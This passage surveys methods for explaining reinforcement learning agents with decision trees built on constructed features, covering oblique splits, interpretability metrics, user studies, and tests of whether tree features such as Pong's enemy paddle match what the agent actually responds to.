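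The features in the trees vary in quality. In Tic-Tac-Toe, one tree with a single test used a pattern that blocks two crosses in a row. The pattern also required a nearby point to be off the board, which is always true there and only confuses the reader. Preferring the simplest of several equivalent features would have removed the extra condition. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two sides of the board, one tree used a pattern that stops two enemy pieces from linking up. A move that matched the pattern had an estimated 22% chance of being the best one, against 1% for other moves. Another tree began with a pattern that has no known strategic value, and Soemers and colleagues suspect that it reflects weak play by the search that the agent had imitated. If they are right, the tree may accurately describe an agent that had learned a pointless habit.

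All the trees for a game had the same features available, but they used different ones because some predicted a score and others predicted whether a move was good. The prediction target therefore affects which features are selected. These agents are also easier to explain than neural networks in one respect, because they base their decisions on the listed features, so the tree learner starts with the kinds of quantities the agent uses.

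### Oblique splits without a list

An oblique tree needs no operators, no types and no expert, because each split forms its own weighted sum of the raw variables. That makes it cheap for the designer, though not always for the computer. *ORCAID* shows how such a search works for agents with continuous actions, such as the turning force on a joint. It has three stages:

1. Compress the recorded states into fewer dimensions, to make the calculations faster and more stable.
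2. Pick a few states at random and find the flat surface that passes through them. Do this many times and keep the surface that best divides the data.
3. If the error is still too large, improve the weights with an evolutionary algorithm.

Because the actions are continuous, ORCAID scores a split by fitting a linear formula for the action on each side and measuring the remaining error, rather than by using impurity. It then drops terms that contribute little and merges neighbouring regions that can share a formula. For mountain car, the final model consists of two rules and performs as well as the agent.

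ORCAID earned at least as much reward as CART and two other rule learners on eight of nine control tasks. On the ninth, HalfCheetah, its deficit was small and not statistically significant. Its models were also much smaller than CART's on every task except HalfCheetah, where CART's tree performed far worse. Training ORCAID took about 20 seconds on mountain car, compared with 5 seconds for CART, and 30 minutes on HalfCheetah, compared with 15 seconds.

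These comparisons don't show whether oblique splits are better than constructed features, because CART used only the raw variables. A fairer comparison would also give CART differences and ratios.

The example that ORCAID's developers explain in most detail comes from Swimmer, a simulated chain of three links that moves through a fluid. Their model divides the states into two groups with a single test:

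$$0.2\,\alpha_1 + 0.7\,\alpha_2 - 0.6\,u_y + 0.2\,u_x + 0.2\,\omega_1 > 0.4$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the angles of the two joints, $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the velocities of the tip in two directions, and $\omega_1$ is the speed at which joint 1 turns. The developers conclude from the two largest weights that the test picks out states in which the swimmer is folded and has little upward velocity, possibly while it pushes itself forward.

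Reading the test as "folded and not moving up" is plausible, but it covers only two of the five terms, and the other three can decide the outcome. If $\alpha_2$ is 0.5 and $u_y$ is zero, the two main terms add up to 0.35 and the test fails. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 0.3 raises the sum to 0.41 and the test succeeds, although the swimmer's main joint and upward velocity haven't changed. The sum also adds angles to velocities, so the result has no unit, and a typed set of operators would not have allowed it.

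A sum without a name can still be useful. ORCAID's developers reflected the conditions of some rules, for instance by reversing the sign of a joint angle, and made the Swimmer agent follow the reflected rules. In the best case, this raised its reward by 4.2%, which suggests the agent had not fully learned the symmetry of its own body. The evidence on readability is weaker. Six language models rated ORCAID's rules above CART's trees on seven of the nine tasks, but no people took part.

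Oblique splits can also help a designer find named features. If a learned test is "0.52 × own speed − 0.49 × speed of the car ahead", the obvious candidate is the difference between the two speeds. The designer can add that difference as a column, rerun CART and check how much fidelity is lost. If the weights don't resemble any familiar quantity, the designer has to choose between a compact test with no name and a larger tree with readable tests.

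### Which approach to use

None of the experiments above compares all these methods on the same agent, so the advice below rests mostly on how the methods work. The methods also combine well. For example, CART can be given a short typed list together with two or three formulas from an expert, and oblique splits can then show which features are still missing.

| Approach | When it fits | What it requires | Main risk |
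|---|---|---|---|
| enumerate | there are few operators, types rule out most combinations, and the useful features are probably simple | enough memory for every feature in every recorded state | irrelevant features win splits by luck low in the tree |
| evolve | the list is too long and nobody knows which formulas matter | a score that suits trees, limits on operators and several runs | formulas that fit well but have no name |
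| ask an expert | known equations or rules govern the task | someone who can write them down, plus ordinary splits for the remaining cases | the tree reflects the expert's theory more than the agent's behaviour |
| use oblique splits | a small model matters more than named tests, or the designer wants hints for new features | only the raw variables, but more computing time than CART | sums that mix units and resist explanation |

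## Measuring whether the tree became easier to understand

Constructed features are meant to make a tree easier to understand, but most experiments so far have measured fidelity, the share of states in which the tree picks the agent's action, or return, which reflects how well the tree performs the task. A tree can score well on both and still not help a person predict what the agent will do next. There is no agreed measure of how useful a tree is to a person. Researchers have counted the tree's parts, timed a computer running it, and asked people to read it.

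### When fidelity and return disagree

Qian and colleagues distilled one of their weaker LunarLander agents into several surrogates. The decision tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states, compared with 73.0% for a logistic regression. But the tree earned only 45.6% of the agent's return, while the logistic regression earned 198.4%.

One possible reason is that mistakes add up. Suppose a tree has 99% fidelity and its errors are independent. Over an episode of 500 steps, the chance that it makes no mistakes is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Some mistakes, such as a wrong push just before touchdown, also matter far more than others.

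A tree trained to copy a policy's recorded actions can perform much worse than the policy, even on an easy task. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) fitted an ordinary tree to the actions of their best cart-pole policy. The policy earned a return of 500 and the tree earned 66.3. They don't report the tree's fidelity, so it is unclear whether the tree copied the policy poorly everywhere or failed only after reaching states that were missing from the recorded data.

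Silva and colleagues trained trees directly, with a weighted sum in each node and a gradual choice between branches. To make a tree readable, they kept only the variable with the largest weight in each node and replaced the gradual choice with a yes-or-no test. This lowered the return only from 500 to 499.5 on cart-pole, but from 97.9 to −88 on lunar landing. Because the simplified tree is a different policy from the trained one, anyone who simplifies a tree this way should measure its return again, and its fidelity too if it is a surrogate.

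Qian and colleagues treat return as their main measure and fidelity as a secondary check, which suits a controller better than an explanation.

Fidelity also needs a baseline. If an agent keeps its speed in 90% of states, a tree with the single leaf "keep speed" has 90% fidelity but explains nothing about braking. In the extreme case, Qian and colleagues' MsPacman agent always takes the same action, so one leaf copies it perfectly. Reporting agreement separately for each action would show both problems.

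### A perfect copy that is hard to read

INTERPRETER, a 2024 distillation method by Kohler and colleagues, gives CART the difference between every pair of state variables, then turns the finished tree into a short Python program and merges redundant branches. It also drops variables that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle in Pong. In Seaquest this leaves 54 of 172 variables, which cuts the number of pairs from 14,706 to 1,431. Without this step, the computer ran out of memory on some games.

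In one INTERPRETER example, set in a crop simulator, the policy is a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, not a learned agent. The expert applies 27 units of fertiliser 39 days after planting, 35 units at 45 days and 54 units at 80 days. INTERPRETER's program applied the same amounts and earned the same average return. But each of its five tests subtracts another quantity from a nitrogen variable: the days since planting (twice), the grain weight, the growth stage and the biomass. One test is whether nitrogen minus biomass is below −930.64.

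An agronomy expert confirmed that the features the program relied on most made sense, but a reader would struggle to work out the three dosing dates from these tests. If each dose falls on a single day, a tree that tests only the day needs two thresholds per dose, or six tests. The program has fewer tests than that tree but is harder to follow.

### Counting symbols instead of leaves

Leaf counts make trees with constructed features look simpler than they are, because they don't measure how complex each test is. A fairer method is to count every variable, operator, comparison sign and number a reader must read.

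The 50-leaf tree that approximates the rule "brake if $x_1 > x_2$" with raw variables has 49 tests. Each test has three symbols, as in $x_1 < 0.48$, for a total of 147. The single test $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ expresses the same rule with five symbols. The number of tests falls by a factof of 49 and the number of symbols by a factor of about 29, so counting tests exaggerates the gain, which is still large. A raw tree has fewer symbols than the single test only if it has one test itself, and then its fidelity is 75%.

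A reader who wants to work out only one action saves less, because they follow a single path through the tree. If the 50-leaf tree is balanced, that path has at most six tests, or 18 symbols. The constructed feature saves this reader at most 13 symbols, compared with 142 for someone who reads the whole tree.

A constructed feature can also shrink the tree while making the description longer. Suppose an agent changes lane when four conditions hold. The gap ahead in its own lane, $a$, must be under 20 metres. In the next lane, the gaps ahead and behind, $b$ and $c$, must exceed 15 and 10 metres. The distance to its exit, $e$, must exceed 200 metres. A tree can test these conditions one after another, with four tests, five leaves and 12 symbols. If the operators include constants and a minimum, which returns the smaller of two numbers, a single test does the same job:

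$$\min(\min(\min(20 - a,\; b - 15),\; c - 10),\; e - 200) > 0$$

The smallest of the four numbers is positive only if all of them are, so the policy is the same. The tree now has two leaves instead of five, but its single test has 17 symbols, compared with 12 in the whole original tree, and a feature depth of four. Types don't prevent this, since every quantity is a distance in metres. For $k$ conditions, the ordinary tree needs $3k$ symbols and the packed test $4k + 1$. If a maximum operator is also available, any tree with two actions fits into a single test (apart from ties), so a designer can reduce the leaf count to two however complicated the policy is.

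A feature is more worthwhile if the tree uses it several times, because the designer can define it once and give it a name. If its formula has $k$ symbols, the definition takes $k + 2$, including the name and the equals sign, and each test that uses the name takes three. The description gets shorter if

$$T_{\text{raw}} - T_{\text{new}} > \frac{k + 2}{3},$$

where $T_{\text{raw}}$ and $T_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of tests without and with the feature. The depth-six junction feature from the traffic simulator is

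$$\text{sub}(\text{sep}(\text{pos}(i), \text{pos}(\text{fj}(i))),\ \text{sep}(\text{pos}(\text{ba}(\text{twin}(\text{fj}(i)))), \text{pos}(\text{twin}(\text{fj}(i)))))$$

when written out in full. That is 17 symbols, so the feature has to save at least seven three-symbol tests.

The same count works for the programs that Kohler and colleagues printed in 2024. The fertiliser program has five tests of five symbols each, or 25 symbols in total, while the tree that tests only the day would have 18. Their Pong program scored 15.5 with seven comparisons, three of which use the vertical distance between the player's paddle and the ball. Writing out this distance each time takes 15 symbols. Defining it once takes 14, only one fewer, but gives the reader one idea to understand instead of three formulas to compare.

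Symbol counts treat all symbols alike, which is an obvious weakness. The rule "brake if the speed is between 10 and 15 or between 25 and 30" takes four raw tests and 12 symbols. The equivalent test $\big||v - 20| - 7.5\big| < 2.5$ takes nine, if each absolute value counts as one, but it is surely harder to read. The count also doesn't depend on what an expression means. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences between variables stay easy to understand because they represent things like the distance along one axis. That is true of most of them, but three of the 12 differences in the printed Seaquest program mix the two axes. One subtracts the horizontal position of a submarine from the vertical position of a shark. It has as many symbols as the distance between a paddle and a ball. Typed subtraction would have ruled it out.

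So a symbol count is best used as a check on the leaf count. If both fall, the tree really is shorter. If the leaf count falls but the symbol count rises, the constructed feature is justified only if it has a familiar name and meaning.

### Timing a computer in place of a reader

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for measures that need no human readers. They build on simulatability, roughly how easily a person can work through a policy by hand. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton pointed out that this can mean working out a single action or reading the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues approximate the effort of working out one action by the time a computer takes to choose it, and the effort of reading the whole policy by its size in bytes.

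Both measures depend on the software. In the INTERPRETER experiments, a tree with 64 tests for Pong took about 204 microseconds per action when run from a standard machine-learning library and about 10 microseconds as a plain Python program. The tests were the same, so the faster version was no easier to understand. The 2025 study therefore "unfolds" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python with each multiplication, addition and comparison written out in sequence.

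Kohler and colleagues distilled existing networks for 16 tasks: eight simple control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games that used object positions instead of pixels as input. The copies were linear policies, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small neural networks, in 15 combinations of type and size. The trees ranged from 4 to 128 nodes. Repeated runs with different imitation methods and amounts of data produced about 40,000 policies, roughly 35,000 of them for the control problems. For each task, they took the best policy of each type and ran it for 100 new episodes on the same processor.

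Unfolding was necessary because without it, policies of the same type got almost the same score whatever their size, which contradicts user studies in which people found some trees harder to understand than others. After unfolding, trees scored as more interpretable than neural networks when measured by timing, since a tree uses only one path per decision. Size in bytes gave less clear results, and a network could score as more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

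No type of policy was best on every task. On LunarLander, a small network gave the best balance between return and interpretability by either measure, while on Pong a tree did. None of the copies solved Seaquest, which has 180 state variables. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how interpretable a good policy would be, accounting for 81% of the predictive importance for time and 36% for size. This fits the idea that a short list of relevant features helps, although 16 tasks are few, and games with more state variables may simply be harder.

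The validation is weaker than the scale of the study suggests, because it compares the measures with earlier user studies and recruits no new participants. The timings for trees and networks agree with user studies that found trees easier, while the sizes agree with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree. Kohler and colleagues count both results in their favour, so it is hard to see which ranking would have counted against the method.

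Unfolding has a clear advantage for constructed features because the program has to contain the full formula, so a designer can't hide complexity inside a test. The packed lane-change rule, for example, would appear with all its subtractions and minimums. But an operator such as "next vehicle ahead" has to search through the vehicles, and Kohler and colleagues note that loops whose length depends on the state would make a policy's unfolded size change from one step to the next. Readable names would also make a program score worse, since "vertical_velocity" takes 17 bytes and "F13" takes three. Replacing all names with codes of equal length would solve this, but the measure would then ignore names, which are much of what makes a constructed feature readable.

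### Asking people to read the policies

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three cart-pole policies in an online questionnaire: a tree, a rule list (a tree in which one branch of every test ends in an action), and a neural network with weights simple enough for people to do the arithmetic. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states and then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. When shown the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task if given that one.

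Silva and colleagues don't report how many answers were correct, so quick but wrong answers from people using the tree would count in its favour. The study supports using trees, but because the tree and the list tested only single raw variables, it gives no evidence about which features to put in them.

The INTERPRETER survey included constructed features. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies from 0 to 10: a set of polynomial equations, a list of rules from SCoBots, a policy written in formal logic, and INTERPRETER's program. Participants rated whether they could see which properties mattered, follow how the policy used them, trust the policy, and correct it. INTERPRETER's program scored highest on every criterion.

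However, participants were told they did not have to read the policies carefully, and nobody had to predict an action, so the results are first impressions. The policies also came from different methods and differed in length and format, so the survey can't show whether the differences between variables helped.

Kohler and colleagues gave a more practical demonstration by editing a program. Seaquest's instructions say to rescue divers, but the agent gets no reward for saving each one and mostly fights sharks. At the top of the program, they added one rule that sends the submarine up if it has a diver. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. This shows that experts who had designed the method could find the right place for a useful change, but not that an outsider could.

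*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022), the most careful of these experiments, tests a different kind of shortcut. Participants saw a tree and an agent's position in a 20 × 20 maze, and predicted the agent's next move. A complete tree had an action in every leaf, while a contrastive tree could have a leaf marked "same as Alice" instead of an action. Alice was a character whose simple rule participants had memorised: go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if blocked.

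Small trees had four or five leaves and large trees nine or ten. Narayanan and colleagues tested all four combinations of sizes:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct, complete | Correct, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | no significant difference | complete | 86% | 80% |
| small | large | complete | complete | 83% | 72% |
| large | small | no significant difference | no significant difference | 84% | 92% |
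| large | large | complete | no significant difference | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The most relevant comparison is in the third row, where the contrastive tree had about half as many leaves because part of the policy was in Alice's rule, yet people were no faster with it. A constructed feature moves content out of the tree in a similar way, and the reader has to remember or look up what it means. The comparison is loose, since Alice's rule replaces actions rather than tests, and participants had to remember it. A feature with a familiar name such as "gap to the car ahead" should be much less of a burden. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that halving the number of leaves halves the effort of understanding a tree.

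This study was limited by its policies, which were randomly generated rules, not trained agents, though the trees matched them in over 99% of sampled states. Narayanan and colleagues also recruited 87 people online and excluded the 36 (over 40%) who failed the practice questions after two attempts, so the results describe people who can already read a small tree.

Qian and colleagues asked 50 people four questions about a MsPacman tree with unnamed features. Participants had to work out the tree's action from feature values, then rate their trust in it from 1 to 5. The results appear only as charts, without exact accuracy figures. It is unclear which tree participants saw, because the questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree starts with feature 13. The values do fit the tree in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*,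 whose study had 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning.

To answer the second question on that older tree, the reader compares three features with their thresholds. Feature 12 is 6,892.513, below 14,173.283, so the reader goes left. Feature 4 is 765.015, below 2,304.729, so the reader goes left again. Feature 2 is 6,187.522, below 6,694.608, so the answer is action 7. Anyone who can compare two numbers can get this right, so correct predictions show only that people can trace a tree. The trust ratings are even harder to interpret, because a reader who can't tell what the features mean has no good grounds for high or low trust.

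The four studies measured different things:

| Study | People analysed | Stated opinion | Correct predictions | Time | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | 15 | yes | collected but not reported | yes | no |
| INTERPRETER survey, Kohler and colleagues | 19 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 51 | yes, on difficulty | yes | yes | no |
| Qian and colleagues | 50 | no, apart from trust | yes, in charts | yes, in charts | yes, in charts |

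### The comparison still to make

None of these studies shows people the same policy with and without constructed features. An experiment that did so could use the highway task, because many people know how to drive, and a trained agent in place of a hand-written controller. Each participant would see only one tree, since anyone who had learned the agent's rule from one version would find the next one easier. Random assignment to four groups would separate the possible causes of any benefit:

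| Group | Tree | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| raw | raw positions and speeds, with as many leaves as it needs | the usual starting point |
| constructed | named features such as "gap to the car ahead" | the full effect of constructed features |
| unnamed | the constructed tree, with formulas but no names | the effect of the names |
| small raw | raw variables, with as many leaves as the constructed tree | the effect of size alone |

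The raw and constructed trees should have fidelity within about one percentage point of each other, measured on the same held-out states and for each action separately. Otherwise, a tree might seem clearer only because it leaves out the difficult cases. The small raw tree will usually have lower fidelity because of its size. If no raw tree of reasonable size matches the constructed one, that is worth reporting, but the experiment then can't separate readability from accuracy.

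Participants would predict the agent's action in about ten states. The main score should count only states where every tree agrees with the agent, so that nobody loses marks for reading a faulty tree correctly. Participants would answer half the questions while looking at the tree and half from memory, because tracing a path and remembering a rule are different skills. They would also name one change to the traffic that would make the agent act differently, which would be hard for someone who had only compared numbers, as in the MsPacman questions.

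The share of correct predictions should be the main measure, with time and ratings of difficulty as secondary ones. To measure trust usefully, the researchers could add a few states in which the tree is wrong, reveal the agent's real action, and check whether trust ratings fall.

Such an experiment would need more people than the earlier ones. Suppose the raw tree leads to 75% correct answers and the constructed tree to 85%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

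$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.75 \cdot 0.25 + 0.85 \cdot 0.15)}{(0.85 - 0.75)^2} \approx 247$$

independent answers. Ten answers from one person are not independent. If their correlation is 0.2, the number rises by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, to about 690 answers. That means roughly 70 people in each group, or 280 in total.

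## Checking that the features are ones the agent responds to

A surrogate tree can match every recorded action by testing a feature that the agent ignores, so a person can read the tree correctly and still misunderstand the agent. Suppose the car ahead shows its brake lights whenever it slows down. A tree that tests the lights and a tree that tests the car's deceleration make the same predictions in every recorded state, even if the agent responds to only one of the two. The difference matters only when one occurs without the other, for example when a bulb fails.

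### What recorded actions can establish

Bewley and colleagues present their method as a way to learn the representation an agent uses from nothing but its states and actions. Their objective adds up the penalties for wrong predictions over the recorded states $s_1, \dots, s_N$. Now take two features $f$ and $g$ with

$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, N.$$

Swapping $f$ for $g$ in any tree leaves every prediction on the record unchanged, so the total penalty is the same. CART then has to break the tie by something unrelated to the agent, such as column order, and more data from the same situations doesn't change this.

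Bewley and colleagues could have tested the claim directly in the traffic experiment, because they knew which six features the first controller used. But they report only how many features each tree used, not which ones. The larger trees were almost as accurate as a tree with only the six true features, but a set of close substitutes would have been just as accurate.

How much of a problem this is depends on how the two features are related:

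| Relation | Example | What can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| equal in every possible state | on a simple loop, a vehicle's own speed and the speed of the vehicle in front of the one behind it | nothing, and nobody needs to |
| different formulas, but the same test in every state | $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 / x_2 > 1$, for positive speeds | only a look inside the network |
| equal in the visited states only | brake lights and deceleration | states outside the record |
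| strongly correlated in the visited states | the ball and the enemy's paddle in Pong | the few recorded states where they differ, or new states |

The last two rows are the ones to worry about, and the agent's own habits can cause them. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding: an agent that keeps to certain routes creates correlations that hold only on those routes. *Breaking Habits* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must bring a key to a door. The trained agent always has the key by the time it reaches location 6, so "is at location 6" and "has the key" agree throughout its usual route. In symbols,

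$$R(L = 6) = +1, \qquad R(\text{do}(L = 6)) = \pm 1,$$

where "do" means that someone places the agent at location 6 instead of waiting for it to arrive. The reward then depends on whether it has the key. The definition in *Breaking Habits* concerns rewards and transitions, but the same contrast applies to actions. It also means that a very consistent agent leaves a poor record for this purpose, because it rarely visits a state where two such features differ.

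An extreme case is a feature that never changes. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot learned from demonstrations to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background appeared with horizontal pulling. The researchers then tested the robot with a white background throughout. It succeeded only 44% of the time, often pulling horizontally despite a book on top, which made that book fall. A classifier trained to distinguish failed states from successful ones attributed the failures to the stacked book. It could hardly have attributed them to the background, which was the same in every test.

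This robot didn't learn from rewards and the classifier was not a surrogate tree, but CART has the same limitation because it can't split on a constant column. INTERPRETER deletes such columns to save memory. Deleting them doesn't hurt predictions of the recorded actions, but the agent may still respond to a deleted variable if it changes.

### The enemy paddle in Pong

The best-documented case in reinforcement learning is Pong. The game moves the enemy's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the vertical positions of the ball and the enemy's paddle every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 0.996 between them.

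A rough calculation shows how good a stand-in this makes the paddle. If both positions have standard deviation $\sigma$, their difference has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1 - 0.996)} \approx 0.09\,\sigma.$$

The player's paddle can move over about 156 pixels. If the ball's position is spread evenly over a similar range, $\sigma$ is about 45 pixels and the typical difference is about 4 pixels. The player's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so a player that copied the enemy's vertical position would usually hit the ball.

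Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem when they followed one decision through the tree of a SCoBot, their agent that acts only on named objects and relations. The tree tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. They suggest that the enemy's paddle was a more reliable signal because the ball flickers in the game's graphics.

The tree alone did not establish that the agents relied on the enemy's paddle. The paddle's position and the ball's have a correlation of 0.996, so CART could easily pick the paddle when copying a network that follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues therefore tested agents trained on the ordinary game in altered versions, including one where the enemy was invisible but still played. Both the SCoBots and the pixel agents fell to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7 on a scale from −21 to 21. The pixel agents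 contain no tree, so a tree learner's choice between two correlated features can't explain their drop.

An invisible enemy has a drawback as a test, because a network may fail simply because the picture looks unfamiliar. The other version keeps the enemy in view. As *HackAtari* (2024) defines it, the "lazy" enemy stands still after returning the ball until the player hits it. While the ball travels towards the player, the enemy's position no longer follows it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this version on agents from several learning algorithms:

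| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, object masks | 18 | 12 |
| PPO, binary masks | 19 | 12 |

The last two agents saw images showing only the objects. They and IMPALA, which uses a different network, lost far less performance than the others, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable. Blüml and colleagues also tested at least eight people per game, and those who played Pong did better against the lazy enemy than against the ordinary one, so the lazy version was not harder to play.

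*Does DQN really learn?* (2022) points to another weakness of these agents. A DQN agent learned a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent can't return, and this shot may fail against an opponent that behaves differently. This probably explains some lost points, but not a score of −15, because a failed kill shot only prolongs the rally and the agent loses a point only when it misses the ball. Comparing the agent's actions state by state would be stronger evidence than the final score, which doesn't show in which states the agent went wrong.

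Heat maps that mark the important parts of the screen would not have exposed the problem. Delfosse and colleagues' maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looks sensible. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), the maps of another strong Pong agent showed that it attended to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached. Such maps show where on the screen a change would affect the network, but not which quantity the network extracts from that area.

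Delfosse and colleagues slightly overstate the problem's novelty when they call it "previously unknown". *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already compared two opponents in a home-made Pong. One always tracked the ball, and the other moved at random when the ball was moving away from it. Agents trained against the constant tracker scored better, but the study suggested that they might have used its paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. The SCoBots work added a readable test that identified the suspicious feature, followed by an experiment to check it.

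### Removing the enemy from the agent's input

Delfosse and colleagues trained a guided SCoBot without the enemy's paddle among its features. In ordinary Pong, it did about as well as the SCoBot with all features (17.5 against 17.2). When the enemy was hidden, only the guided agent could still play, though the paper shows these scores only in a chart. The two agents were therefore responding to different things despite their similar returns, and ordinary play would not have revealed the difference.

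The guided agent had also lost several other features, such as colours and speeds, but losing these seems unlikely to have protected it when the enemy was hidden. As a second remedy, Delfosse and colleagues gave an agent an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and they report that this agent did not rely on the enemy either.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to a control task with 12 inputs. Four are physical variables, and the other eight correlate with the best action during training but become noise in the test. The policy network receives only the physical variables, so it can't depend on the rest. This guarantee is stronger than a penalty for using bad features, but someone has to know which features are bad, and in Pong the hint came from the tree.

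Removing a feature from the tree but not from the agent can make the explanation more reassuring and less accurate. If the designer deletes the enemy's position from the surrogate's columns but leaves the network unchanged, CART will use the ball instead and fidelity will hardly change. The tree will then describe an agent that follows the ball, while the network still follows the enemy. A surrogate's candidate features should therefore cover everything the agent can see, including things it ought to ignore.

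### A test for rival features

No study described here runs the complete check on a tree with constructed features, but its parts are all available. For an important feature in the tree, it could go as follows:

1. **List the rivals.** Find every candidate that can split the recorded states in nearly the same way, say with at least 95% of them on the same side. Include any features that an earlier step discarded as duplicates, because these are the closest rivals of all. It is worth saving them for this purpose.
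2. **Refit the tree.** Draw a new sample from the recorded episodes, with replacement, grow a new tree, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. Count how often each rival appears.
3. **Find states where the rivals disagree.** Some may be in the record. Otherwise, edit the simulator's state, or let trees built on different rivals control the agent's body and see where they end up.
4. **Compare the agent's actions there.** Ask the original policy what it would do in each of these states, and see which rival predicts it.

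Refitting on a sample of whole episodes is better than refitting on a sample of single states, because neighbouring states are so alike that a random half of them contains almost the same information as the full set. Marton and colleagues note that changing a split near the top of a tree can alter the paths of many states. If two features split the states almost equally well at the root, swapping one for the other may therefore change most of the features below it. This may partly explain why Ding and colleagues found that copies of one agent differed from run to run.

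If the chosen features vary from tree to tree, that is a reason to doubt them, but choosing the same feature every time doesn't prove that the agent responds to it. If two columns are identical, a learner that always takes the first will pick the same one in all 100 trees. A stand-in can also be chosen every time if it is less noisy than the feature the agent responds to, as the enemy's paddle may be compared with a flickering ball.

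*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) follows the common practice of adding states that the tree itself reaches, which already collects some of the states needed for the third step. A tree that relies on the wrong feature tends to leave the agent's usual route, and the rival features are most likely to diverge off that route.

Here is an invented example. An agent on the highway either brakes or keeps its speed. One tree brakes if the agent is faster than the car ahead, and a rival tree brakes if the gap is under 20 metres. In the recorded traffic, the two tests nearly always agree:

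| States | Number | Speed test matches agent | Gap test matches agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| recorded, tests agree | 990 | 980 | 980 |
| recorded, tests disagree | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| created, tests disagree | 200 | 16 | 184 |

On the recorded data, the speed test has a fidelity of 98.6% and the gap test 98.4%, so a learner that chooses by error count picks the speed test. If it refits on resampled states (treated as independent to keep the arithmetic simple), it picks the speed test about 68% of the time and the gap test about 21%, with ties in the rest. Refitting shows that the choice is unstable, but it still favours the speed test, which is the wrong one.

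The 200 created states show that the agent brakes mainly in response to the gap, not the speed difference. In 100 of them, the car ahead is 10 metres away but faster than the agent, and in the other 100 it is 40 metres away but slower. The agent brakes in 93 of the close states and 9 of the distant ones, so the gap test is right in 184 states and the speed test in 16. If each test were right in about 100 states, that would suggest that the agent uses both features or some third one.

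It helps to create the states in pairs that differ in one respect. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) does this with agents that choose tools, such as a search engine, to answer questions. It gives the agent each question with and without a misleading cue and compares how often the agent picks the suspect tool. It measures tool choice rather than the final answer because an agent can run a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. The same reasoning applies to driving, where a car may brake for the wrong reason and still arrive safely.

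Constructed features make it harder to create pairs of states that differ in only one feature. Moving the car ahead changes the gap, but also the time needed to catch up and the distance between that car and the next one. Changing the agent's own speed changes every relative speed. The designer should list which other candidate features change in each pair, and vary the pairs so that none of them changes every time the tested feature does. The states also need to be physically possible and fairly close to ones the agent has encountered, or the agent may react only because they are unusual.

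### When the tree is the policy

If the tree itself chooses the actions, there is no separate network that might be using other features, so each test on the path to an action is part of how the agent chose it. But the agent may still have learned to rely on a misleading feature.

Marton and colleagues give an example with SYMPOL, their algorithm for training a tree directly by reinforcement learning. In the task, called DistShift, the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal on a small grid. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. Each test in the tree checks whether a certain object is on a certain square near the agent.

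The agent solved the task consistently, with an average reward of 0.939, against 0.951 for a neural network. But its tree showed that it had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned to go around lava or to look for the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it on random layouts, the new tree included tests for the goal, and the agent solved the altered task.

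They report that policies without a readable form failed in the same way, so the tree didn't prevent the mistake, but it did reveal it before anyone had designed a test for it. The example is small, though. It covers one simple task and shows a few routes rather than success rates over many layouts. The people who read the tree had also built the method, and they knew that DistShift exists to test for this kind of failure.

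A surrogate tree might not have revealed the problem. In a fixed layout, a successful agent passes through almost the same squares every time, so "wall on the right", "goal ahead" and "in the top row" may all fit its actions. CART could have picked a test on the goal and produced a sensible-looking tree for an agent that was only following the wall. The surrogates in this experiment earned 0.952 and 0.954, so their rewards would not have exposed the error.

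### When a predictive feature is enough

For some purposes, a feature that predicts the agent's actions is useful whether or not the agent responds to it. Someone who only wants to anticipate the agent's next move, in the environment where the agent was recorded, can use the enemy's paddle as well as the ball. Such a feature is also useful in an alarm for unusual behavior, since a broken correlation is one of the things the alarm should detect.

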